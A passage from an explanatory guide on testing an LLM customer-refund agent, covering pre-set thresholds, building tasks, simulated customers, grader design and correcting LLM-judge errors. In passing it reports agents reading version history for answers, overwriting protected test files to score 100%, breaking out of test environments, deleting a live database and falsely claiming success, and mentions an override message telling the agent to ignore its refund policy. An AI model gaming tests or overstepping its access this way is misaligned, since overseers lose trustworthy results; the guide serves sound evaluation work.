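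The team should set the thresholds before running any test, because people who have seen a result can usually find a reason to accept it. Suppose the agent succeeds on 780 of 1,000 tasks. The team rereads the failures and removes 30 tasks it decides were unfair. The score is now 780 out of 970, or 80.4%, and the agent passes. Each removal may have been reasonable, but nobody checked the 780 successes for tasks that were unfairly easy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly chose their measures before running their experiments, because they expected to find that reliability was improving slowly and didn't want that expectation to influence the choice.

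Along with the two numbers, the team should record what counts as a request, who decides ambiguous cases, and who can change a threshold. If a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, the team can change it and test again on new tasks.

### What can be given a number

The shop can express both thresholds as numbers because it can run many requests and count the results, but this does not work for every limitation. In its 2025 *Outline* of a standard for AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that some characteristics can be tested in theory but are infeasible to address in practice. The limitations of an LLM-based system fall into four groups, according to what a tester can do about them.

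| What testers can do | Limitation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in an ordinary sample | Failed tasks | Share of trials that end in the wrong outcome |
| Count it in an ordinary sample | Missed documents | Share of the necessary policy passages that the retriever does not return |
| Count it in an ordinary sample | Unsupported claims | Share of statements in replies that have no basis in the policy pages or order record |
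| Count it in an ordinary sample | Cost | Average cost per request, and the cost that the dearest 1% exceed |
| Count it in an ordinary sample | Delay | Time within which half of requests finish, and time within which 99% do |
| Put an upper limit on it | Rare severe errors | The highest rate that is still plausible given the test results |
| Search for it | Deliberate attacks | Number of attacks that worked, with the hours and methods that testers used |
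| Search for it | Unforeseen failures | Number of new kinds of failure per 100 transcripts read |
| Watch for it in use | Long-term effects on users | Change over several months, such as a rise in false damage claims |

Averages can hide very slow or expensive requests. If a system handles 10,000 requests a day and one in a hundred takes more than a minute, 100 customers a day wait that long, even if half of all requests finish within four seconds. The agent may also be repeating itself in these slow requests, so the slowest and most expensive transcripts are worth reading.

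A test of practical size will usually miss rare errors. If the agent reveals an address in one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including a disclosure. If the test finds none, the shop can set only an upper limit on the rate, and that limit depends on how many requests it ran.

The failure rate in ordinary use doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose that a message telling the agent to ignore its refund policy works on average once in 500 attempts. A sample of ordinary customer messages would show no such failures, because nobody in it is trying the attack. But a fraudster who sends the message 500 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, and can then repeat whatever worked. Testers can report which attacks they tried and how long they spent, but they cannot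 calculate from this the probability that the next attacker will fail.

The search for unforeseen failures is just as open-ended, although each discovery improves the next round of testing. The repeated claims for broken lamps described earlier would be an unforeseen failure until somebody noticed the pattern. The team can then write tasks in which a customer reports a fifth broken lamp, and count how often the agent checks the four earlier claims.

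Measuring long-term effects takes real people and time. If customers gradually learn that the agent pays small claims without asking for a photograph, some may begin to invent damage. A test before release cannot measure this because customers have not yet had the chance to learn how the agent handles claims.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to set test thresholds in advance. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 9* requires them to test a system before they put it on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. They must first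 try to remove or reduce risks through design, which supports building limits into the refund tool before measuring how well the LLM behaves.

Article 9 sets no numerical limits. "At most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests" has the form the law calls for, but the provider would have to choose between 1 and 5 and defend that choice.

This rule will not apply to most shops. *Annex III* of the Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. It does not list refund agents. The entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but it would probably cover the shop's agent if the shop extended it to decide which customers could buy on credit.

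As of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet apply to anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules after delays in preparing the technical standards companies would use to comply. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

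American guidance from NIST is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on tests that are run and scored automatically. The draft covers defining the objective, choosing benchmarks to fit it, running the tests and reporting the results. NIST says these tests are useful for organisations short of time or expertise but cannot meet every objective. A separate NIST report from February 2026 covers the statistical uncertainty of benchmark scores.

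NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a broader draft framework, published in August, for building an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the draft's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this, having seen organisations become good at proving they had completed an assessment without showing they had assessed the right risk.

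According to Marks, the draft also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. This applies to thresholds fixed in advance, because they are targets. If the shop's engineers reword the prompt after every test until 80% of the same 1,000 tasks succeed, they will have met the threshold for those tasks but learned less about how the system will handle the next 1,000 customers. Without a threshold, though, they would again be tempted to accept whatever result they got. It is better to keep some tasks that the engineers never see and apply the thresholds to those.

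### When light testing is enough

An early prototype does not need all this. Its design may change every week, so the results of a large set of tests may soon be out of date. Early failures also tend to be frequent and easy to find. If a prototype fails on 30% of requests, ten independently chosen requests have a 97% chance of revealing at least one failure. The team can read all ten transcripts in an afternoon and fix what it finds.

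The same ten requests become much less useful as the agent improves. Once it fails on one request in a hundred, all ten will succeed about 90% of the time, and a team that keeps testing this way will think the agent is finished.

Light testing is also safe only while a mistake can do no damage, as when the prototype works on a test copy of the shop and only its developers read its replies. It stops being safe once the refund tool can move real money, the LLM can see real customers' records, or a customer receives a reply that nobody has checked. Teams can cross these lines without deciding to. An engineer may connect the live order database for a demonstration because the test copy is out of date, and leave it connected. Replit's assistant was working on an application still under development, but the database it deleted was live. The shop can guard against this by withholding the live payment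 credentials from the team until the agent has met both thresholds.

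## Building the test tasks and the test environment

The shop's thresholds apply to future customer requests, but the team can only test the agent on prepared tasks. A score of 80% is informative only if the tasks resemble those requests, each task has a right answer, and the test copy of the shop behaves like the real one.

### Collecting tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with a small set of 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to an agent early in development usually have effects large enough to show up in a set that size. Developers can take these tasks from the checks they already do by hand, and from the bug tracker and support queue. A finished product needs more tasks from several sources, because each source leaves something out.

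| Source | What it supplies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests, sampled at random | Customers' own wording and the usual mix of problems | Rare cases, new products, and customers who gave up before writing |
| Past failures | Mistakes that have already cost money | Failures that nobody noticed, and new kinds that only the agent will make |
| Cases written by refund staff | Hard policy questions and known frauds | Anything staff have not thought of, and the way customers write |
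| Tasks generated by an LLM | Many variations at low cost | Rules the generator overlooks, and the vagueness of real customers |

When the team turns a real customer request into a test task, it has to restore the records to how they stood when the customer wrote. By the time the team finds a complaint about a broken lamp, for example, the order record may already show a refund. The team also has to replace names, addresses and card details.

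Staff who write test cases can work through the shop's own list of possible failures or a published one. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, mentions failures such as processing the wrong refund, falsely claiming to have acted and exceeding permitted limits.

Generated tasks can fill gaps in a test suite, but they can also miss rules that need testing. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had an LLM read an airline's customer-service policy, extract 30 requirements and write three tasks for each. None of the 90 tasks tested the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, even though the set looked complete. When the same generator read a shop's policy, it extracted no requirement about transferring customers to staff. A team can find such gaps before running any tasks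 by listing which ones cover each rule.

### Generating tasks from expected behaviour

An LLM that writes questions from a document tends to follow the document's structure, whereas customers start from their own problems. Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, therefore started from a description of the product. They borrowed a format from behaviour-driven development, a practice in which software teams write down what a user should experience before they write the code. A specification for the refund agent might read:

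- *Scenario:* refund for part of a bundle.
- *Given:* a customer bought three items together with a voucher.
- *When:* the customer returns one of them.
- *Then:* the agent refunds that item's share of the price as a voucher and pays no cash.

The method turns such specifications into tests in six steps.

1. An LLM reads the description of the system and writes 300 specifications.
2. A program picks 30, each time adding the one that most increases the variety of the set and the number of documents it covers.
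3. The researchers drop specifications that no available document can support, which usually leaves 10 to 15.
4. For each specification, a program retrieves relevant documents, links those that share names or table fields, and extracts chains of five linked documents.
5. An LLM uses these chains to write ten conversations of seven questions each, with expected answers.
6. Automatic checks and then human reviewers correct or remove faulty questions.

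Bhagat and colleagues tried this on two trivia assistants and an airline assistant, and reported failure rates twice as high as on existing datasets written by people. One trivia assistant using GPT-4o failed 63% of the new questions about celebrities' influence on politics, compared with 24.6% of all questions in an older dataset, but this compares one hard scenario with an average. When the new and existing questions were based on the same documents, the failure rate on the new ones was about 1.4 times as high, at 32.2% compared with 22.3% for celebrities and 44.0% compared with 32.2% for sports.

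Harder questions are not necessarily the ones customers ask. Ten people who rated the airline specifications found 84% realistic but only 65% relevant. Raters judged 81% to 84% of the generated material correct before human review, compared with 87% to 90% for the human-written datasets. A shop that skipped the review might have a wrong answer key for one task in six. Bhagat and colleagues also say their method does not handle complex policy questions, which make up much of a refund agent's work. It is best to have refund staff check generated tasks against the policy before using them.

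### Weighting the tasks and keeping some unseen

A good test set contains more hard and rare cases than customers send, because otherwise it would have too few to learn from. The team then has to correct for this when it calculates the overall score. Suppose the shop has 1,000 tasks of three kinds, with these invented results:

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Tasks in the set | Success rate |
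|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims that the policy allows | 75% | 400 | 88% |
| Complicated claims that the policy allows | 10% | 300 | 45% |
| Requests to refuse or hand to staff | 15% | 300 | 70% |

The agent succeeds on 697 of the 1,000 tasks, or about 70%, which is below the 80% threshold. Weighting each success rate by its share of real requests gives

0.75 × 88% + 0.10 × 45% + 0.15 × 70% = 81%

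and the agent passes. The weights are estimates too, though. If complicated claims made up 20% of requests and simple ones 65%, the score would be 77%. The shop should take the shares from its request logs and fix them along with the thresholds.

The team also needs the separate results, because an overall score can rise even when the agent completely fails at one kind of task. Yadav deliberately broke an agent in seven ways and reran the tests. In one version, the agent lost its tool for cancelling reservations. It then failed all three of the hand-written airline tasks that needed the tool and that it had passed before, but its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because results on other tasks changed by chance.

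The total score is poor at detecting a broken part. If *b* of *N* tasks depend on a part and currently pass, breaking that part can lower the score by at most *b*/*N*. In Yadav's experiment this limit was 3/50, or six percentage points, but only drops of more than ten points counted as a detection. Separate scores for the tasks that used the tool revealed the fault. This evidence is weak because each task ran once and two of the three original passes did not recur in later runs, but the limit does not depend on the experiment. If ten of the shop's 1,000 tasks involve vouchers, an agent that fails every voucher request loses at most one percentage point before weighting.

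Keeping some tasks hidden from the developers, as recommended earlier, guards against overfitting to the visible ones. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) showed that such overfitting can take many forms. The risk is greater when software tunes the agent. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), an LLM rewrites an agent's prompt until the visible tests pass, and hidden tests then check whether the improvement carries over. The method also generates faulty prompts to see whether the visible tests catch them. The shop could do something similar by deleting "within 30 days" from its agent's instructions and policy pages. If no task failed as a result, the set would need more tasks about late claims.

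The hidden tasks should be selected at random, so that they are as hard as the visible ones, and someone outside the development team should keep them. Near-copies, such as two broken-lamp tasks with different names, should either both be hidden or both be visible. Once developers have read the transcript of a hidden task, the task is no longer hidden and the team needs to replace it.

### Writing a task with a clear right answer

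Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough if two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. Many published tasks would not meet this standard. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) judged that 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions in *τ-bench* lacked necessary detail. In some, the customer was to pay with "the credit card" when the account had several, so an agent could make a reasonable choice of card and still fail.

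A complete version of the lamp task might look like this.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The test clock reads 14 May. Order 4417 contains one lamp, which cost $40 and arrived on 5 May. The same customer's order 4452, a bookcase, is due on 20 May. Neither order has a refund. The policy pages contain the rule "Full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery". |
| Request | "The lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. I'd like my $40 back." |
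| What the customer knows | The base is cracked. The customer will send a photograph if the agent asks for one, and does not want a replacement. |
| Required outcome | The payment provider's test records show exactly one refund for order 4417, of $40, to the card that paid for it. The agent tells the customer about it. |
| Forbidden side effects | Any other refund, credit or replacement. Any change to order 4452 or to another customer's records. Any disclosure of another customer's details. |
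| Reference solution | Look up order 4417, retrieve the damaged-goods rule, call the refund tool once for $40, and tell the customer that the refund has gone through. |

The *reference solution* is a known way to pass the task. Running it as a script shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct result. The agent may take a different route, such as asking for the photograph first. The team should also run wrong solutions, such as paying twice, refunding the bookcase or doing nothing, and confirm that the grader rejects each one.

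The set needs tasks in which the agent should refuse, because an agent that always pays would pass every task like the one above. The simplest way to write one is to change a single fact in an existing task. If the lamp arrived on 1 April, 43 days before the request, the agent should refuse and explain the 30-day limit. Anthropic found such pairs useful when it built web-search tests for Claude, because tests that only covered questions needing a search would have rewarded a model that searched for everything.

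Refusals are hard to grade from the database alone, because a correct refusal leaves it unchanged and so does an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. According to *Veritas* (2026), the reference solution leaves the database unchanged in 24 airline tasks of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, so database checks cannot distinguish a correct run from inaction.

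Database checks can miss a transfer to staff in the same way. When Yadav instructed an agent to transfer every customer to a person, its success rate on the generated retail tasks did not drop under database checks but fell 20 points under an LLM judge that read the transcripts. For the late lamp claim, the criterion should therefore require the right explanation as well as an unchanged payment record. Running an agent that does nothing through the whole set is an easy way to find tasks that lack such a requirement.

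### A simulated customer-service desk

Many tests of this kind copy the design of *τ-bench*. An LLM plays the customer, following instructions that describe who the customer is and what they want. The agent under test sees the customer's messages but not these instructions. It has a written policy and tools, some of which read the database (find a user by e-mail address, look up an order) while others change it (exchange the items in an order). When the conversation ends, a program grades the final database and the agent's messages, as described earlier.

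Because the program compares the database with one intended state, each task must have a single correct result. A real customer might accept either a refund or a new lamp, so the task must specify which one the customer wants, or the grader must accept both. To find mistakes in the tasks, the designers ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reread the tasks where it never succeeded.

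### How simulated customers distort results

Changing the simulated customer can change the agent's score considerably. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, usually by giving information before the agent asked for it. Early disclosure barely affected the success rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call per conversation, so the agent was passing an easier test than the designers intended. An LLM identified these violations, and one of the researchers checked only a small sample.

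Real customers are harder for an agent to serve than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite and tended to supply names and order numbers all at once. They were also less terse, with only 1% of GPT-4o's messages being short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than people did, but the researchers attributed this to the models' poor instruction-following rather than to realism.

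Simulated customers can overestimate an agent's success on some tasks and underestimate it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 retail tasks, chosen to range evenly from those it never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so that its average success rate in simulation was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, but the typical gap at each level of difficulty was 15 points. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. Part of that gap is to be expected, because tasks chosen for failing five times out of five will usually have a higher success rate when repeated, even with simulated customers. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%),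 a difference that a single simulated customer would not reveal.

Both groups of participants were acting out tasks they had been given. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the participant, who had often misunderstood the instructions or only partly followed them. A real customer with a broken lamp knows what they want, so the success rate might be higher with real customers than with paid participants, but real customers may also be angrier or less patient.

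Better prompts may not make the simulator more realistic. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the gaps by asking the simulator to be less polite, but a prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made one simulator less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. The shop could use real customers' opening messages word for word, and ask employees who have not seen the tasks to play some of the customers. It should also discard and rerun any trial in which the simulated customer broke its instructions, whether the agent passed or failed, because removing only the failures would inflate the score.

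### Errors and leaks in test sets

Even a well-known test set can contain many faulty tasks. Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Its page for the cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, also lists requests that are impossible because their dates have passed among the problems. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors limited the best possible scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, so a company using these tasks to compare two strong agents might have seen no difference.

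To check the tasks, a second person solves each one from the policy alone and compares the result with the answer key. Results from a trial run show which tasks to inspect first. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic treats the task as probably broken. Zhu and colleagues add that an agent that passes only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5's score on one scientific computing benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed faulty tasks and graders and gave the model less restrictive surrounding code.

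Test material can also leak into the product. In December 2025, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed the results of one kind of agent because the file of worked examples in its prompt contained tasks from the test. The shop could make the same mistake by adding good transcripts to the agent's prompt as examples. To catch this, the team can search the prompts, example files, policy index and any training data for the wording and order numbers of its test tasks. A search will miss paraphrases, so the team can also change the names, amounts and dates in some tasks. A sharp fall in the score would suggest the agent had been relying on the originals.

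Agents can find answers in the test environment as well. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history, the record of changes to a set of files, which still contained work from earlier trials. Zhu and colleagues examined a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that kept its test files in a password-protected archive the agent could access. An agent could overwrite the files without knowing the password and score 100% while doing none of the work. Answer keys and graders therefore belong on a separate machine. To check that nothing carries over between trials, a tester can use one trial to save an unusual phrase everywhere the agent can write, then search for it from inside the next trial.

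### A clean copy of the shop for every trial

Each trial of the lamp task has to start with an order that nobody has refunded. If the first trial's refund is still in the records, the agent may correctly decline to pay again in the second, and the grader will record a failure. Leftover data can also raise the score if the agent keeps notes on customers and finds its earlier solution there. The simplest safeguard is to rebuild the database, files, caches and agent memory from the same saved copy before every trial, and delete them afterwards.

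Trials can affect one another even with separate databases. If 50 run at once on a machine without enough memory, many may fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. The harness should record these failures separately and rerun the trials. Tasks that depend on external services can also break. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in one benchmark had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. The shop can avoid this by using saved copies of outside pages. It can also set the test clock to a fixed date, so that a lamp delivered nine days ago stays eligible for a refund whenever the test is run.

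A clean environment should still include the kind of messy data found in the real shop. The saved copy needs customers with similar names, half-finished orders and every policy page the live retriever can reach, including outdated ones. The model version, prompts, tool permissions and time limits should match those the shop intends to release. A test payment provider that accepts every refund instantly would never reproduce the twelve-second delay that led to the $80 payment. The team can program it to respond slowly or reject some refunds, at rates taken from the real provider's logs. Its credentials should work nowhere else, since agents have sometimes broken out of test environments, and the test e-mail service should be unable to reach real customers.

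## Grading the results and measuring the grader's own errors

An agent's own report of success is no substitute for a grader, as Advani's customer-service results showed. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 360 runs of automated systems by hand. The systems reported 132 successes, of which 69 were valid. The others included guesses and claims the evidence did not support.

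An agent may meet the shop's 80% threshold only because its grader is lenient, so the team needs to know how often the grader is wrong.

### Code, people and LLM judges

| Grader | What it can check | Cost for 1,000 trials | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Exactly one $40 refund exists and nothing else has changed | Seconds of computing | Rejects correct results in an unexpected form, and misses whatever its author did not think to test |
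| People | Everything, including whether an explanation is right | 50 hours, at three minutes each | Disagree with one another, get tired, skim long transcripts |
| LLM judge | Whether a reply explains the 30-day limit or reveals another customer's details | $0.75 to $25 | Misses faults, and prefers some answers for irrelevant reasons |

The reading time is invented. The judge's cost assumes 5,000 tokens per transcript and the April 2026 prices that *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists for 21 models.

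Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using LLM judges for the rest, and using people mainly to check the judges. In the lamp task, code can check whether the refund exists, and a judge can check the agent's explanation when it refuses a late claim. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each one answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence.

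The criteria have to cover the faults that matter, and the judge's verdict has to affect the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. People who read 100 of its test conversations confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic check failed none of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The code that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those scores. The study is small and the company was testing its own product, but any team can check for the same mistake by running a transcript with a known fault through the whole grading process.

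### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. The refund agent, for example, might read the policy before or after the order record, and a grader that required one sequence would fail every agent that used the other. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, 15.5% of the 4,651 required tool actions could be done with two or more interchangeable tools. If those actions were spread at random across tasks, 57% of tasks with five required actions would have at least one alternative route (1 − 0.845⁵).

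Even an outcome check can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The people who wrote the policy would have to decide whether using the loophole was acceptable.

Some of the steps an agent takes do matter, though, because it can reach the right final state while breaking a mandatory rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". It is common in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%) but broke a rule in 36% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a difference a company would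 miss if it compared the two models only on outcomes.

*CXBench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks from regulated industries, grades each run's outcome and process separately, because a bank's final records, for example, can't show whether the agent made the required disclosures before filing a dispute.

Procedural checks can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs with perfect outcome scores. One frequent violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which most customers would never notice. The shop should check only the rules it would enforce on its own staff, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an order. *DynamicMCPBench*, for example, accepts any tool with the right effect, requires a particular order only where order matters, and lists forbidden actions.

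### The CORE-Bench correction

In CORE-Bench, the scientific computing benchmark mentioned earlier, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce particular results. Better grading accounted for only part of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%.

The benchmark's maintainers at Princeton University explain the change in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had run every model in the same scaffold, or agent harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which restricted the model less. The score rose to 78% with the same grading, so the change of scaffold accounted for 36 of the 53 points.

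The other 17 points came from faults in the grading and the tasks. To allow for rounding and random variation, the maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on the three results. When all three were identical, the range shrank to a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed from it even slightly. Anthropic gives the example of an answer of 96.12 when the expected value was 96.124991. Some task instructions were also ambiguous. After reading the model's answers, the maintainers marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because it needed a dataset that was no longer online, leaving two failures.

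These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agent scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few answers were close enough to correct for the details of grading to matter. A team should therefore recheck its grader as its agent improves.

The 95% score is not comparable with other agents' scores because the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually checked score for this agent and automatic scores for the rest. Claude Code also does not help every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard scaffold and 42% in Claude Code.

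### What LLM judges favour

A judge that compares two answers may prefer whichever it reads first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts. Norman and colleagues found much lower rates, with medians of 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one.

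Repeating the same comparison does not expose position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts every time, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but a judge that reverses half its verdicts then leaves half the pairs undecided. Answer order would matter if the shop asked a judge which of two versions of its agent had written the better reply, but it doesn't matter when the judge grades a single transcript as pass or fail.

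The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour longer answers. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011 for any of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by 10 to 11 points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Both results could be right if length matters mainly when the answers are otherwise similar.

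Judges also favour their own model's writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. All eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain the gap. The preference appeared both with and without a scoring rubric.

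*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges similarly favored other models of their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in four families of older open models. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect. The shop should choose a judge from a different family than its agent's model. If it is comparing agents built on several families, it needs judges from several families too.

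### Validating a judge against people

To validate a judge, the team has people grade a sample of trials and compares their verdicts with the judge's. At least two members of the refund staff should grade each transcript separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. The team should first check how often the staff agree with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained researchers chose the same label for only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers. If refund staff disagreed that often, the shop would need a clearer criterion before it could tell whether a judge was right.

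Raw agreement is a poor measure when most trials succeed. If 84% of the agent's trials are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the staff 84% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything scores (0.84 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.

Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences between chatbot answers, had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The correction explains only part of that drop, because with three possible labels and chance agreement of one in three, as they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the rest is probably because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties.

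A judge's published score is weak evidence of how well it will grade refund conversations, because judges perform differently on different benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, agreement with the reference labels (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the best judges came close to matching them. No judge exceeded 0.51 on MT-Bench. One model ranked fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench.

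For a pass-or-fail judge, sensitivity and specificity are more informative than kappa. *Sensitivity* is the share of good trials the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad trials it fails. Suppose the refund staff identify 100 good trials and 100 bad ones. If the judge passes 98 good trials and fails 70 bad ones, its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.70. These figures, like the shop's others, are invented.

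### Correcting the score

The judge then grades 1,000 new trials and passes 87% of them. That figure combines good trials it rightly passed with bad trials it wrongly passed:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.87 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.57 / 0.68 ≈ 84%

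We can check this result with 1,000 trials, of which about 838 are good (84% after rounding). The judge passes 821 of the good trials and 49 of the 162 bad ones, for a total of 870 passes.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as those used in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the raw score can be either too high or too low. With the shop's judge, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true rate is below about 94% and too low for any agent above that. It also understates improvement, rising by only 6.8 points when the true rate rises by ten.

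The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, and their errors widen the interval around the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. The judge grades *n* trials, and people label *m*₀ bad trials and *m*₁ good ones.

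| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 87% | 85% to 89% |
| Corrected, treating both rates as exact | 84% | 81% to 87% |
| Corrected, allowing for errors in both rates | 84% | 79% to 89% |

Only the last interval includes values below the shop's 80% threshold, so a team that ignored the errors in the two rates would be too confident that the agent had passed.

Staff could have graded 200 randomly chosen trials without using the judge and gotten the same interval, about 79% to 89%. Lee and colleagues asked when adding a judge to a fixed number of human labels makes an estimate more precise. None of the seven judges they tested did so on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge is more likely to be worth the effort when the team can reuse it to grade many later test runs, provided its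 error rates stay the same.

This judge would be useless for the shop's other threshold, 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests. In 1,000 trials, it would wrongly fail about 20 good ones, far more than the one wrong refund the threshold allows. Code that reads the payment records should count wrong refunds instead.

### When the correction fails

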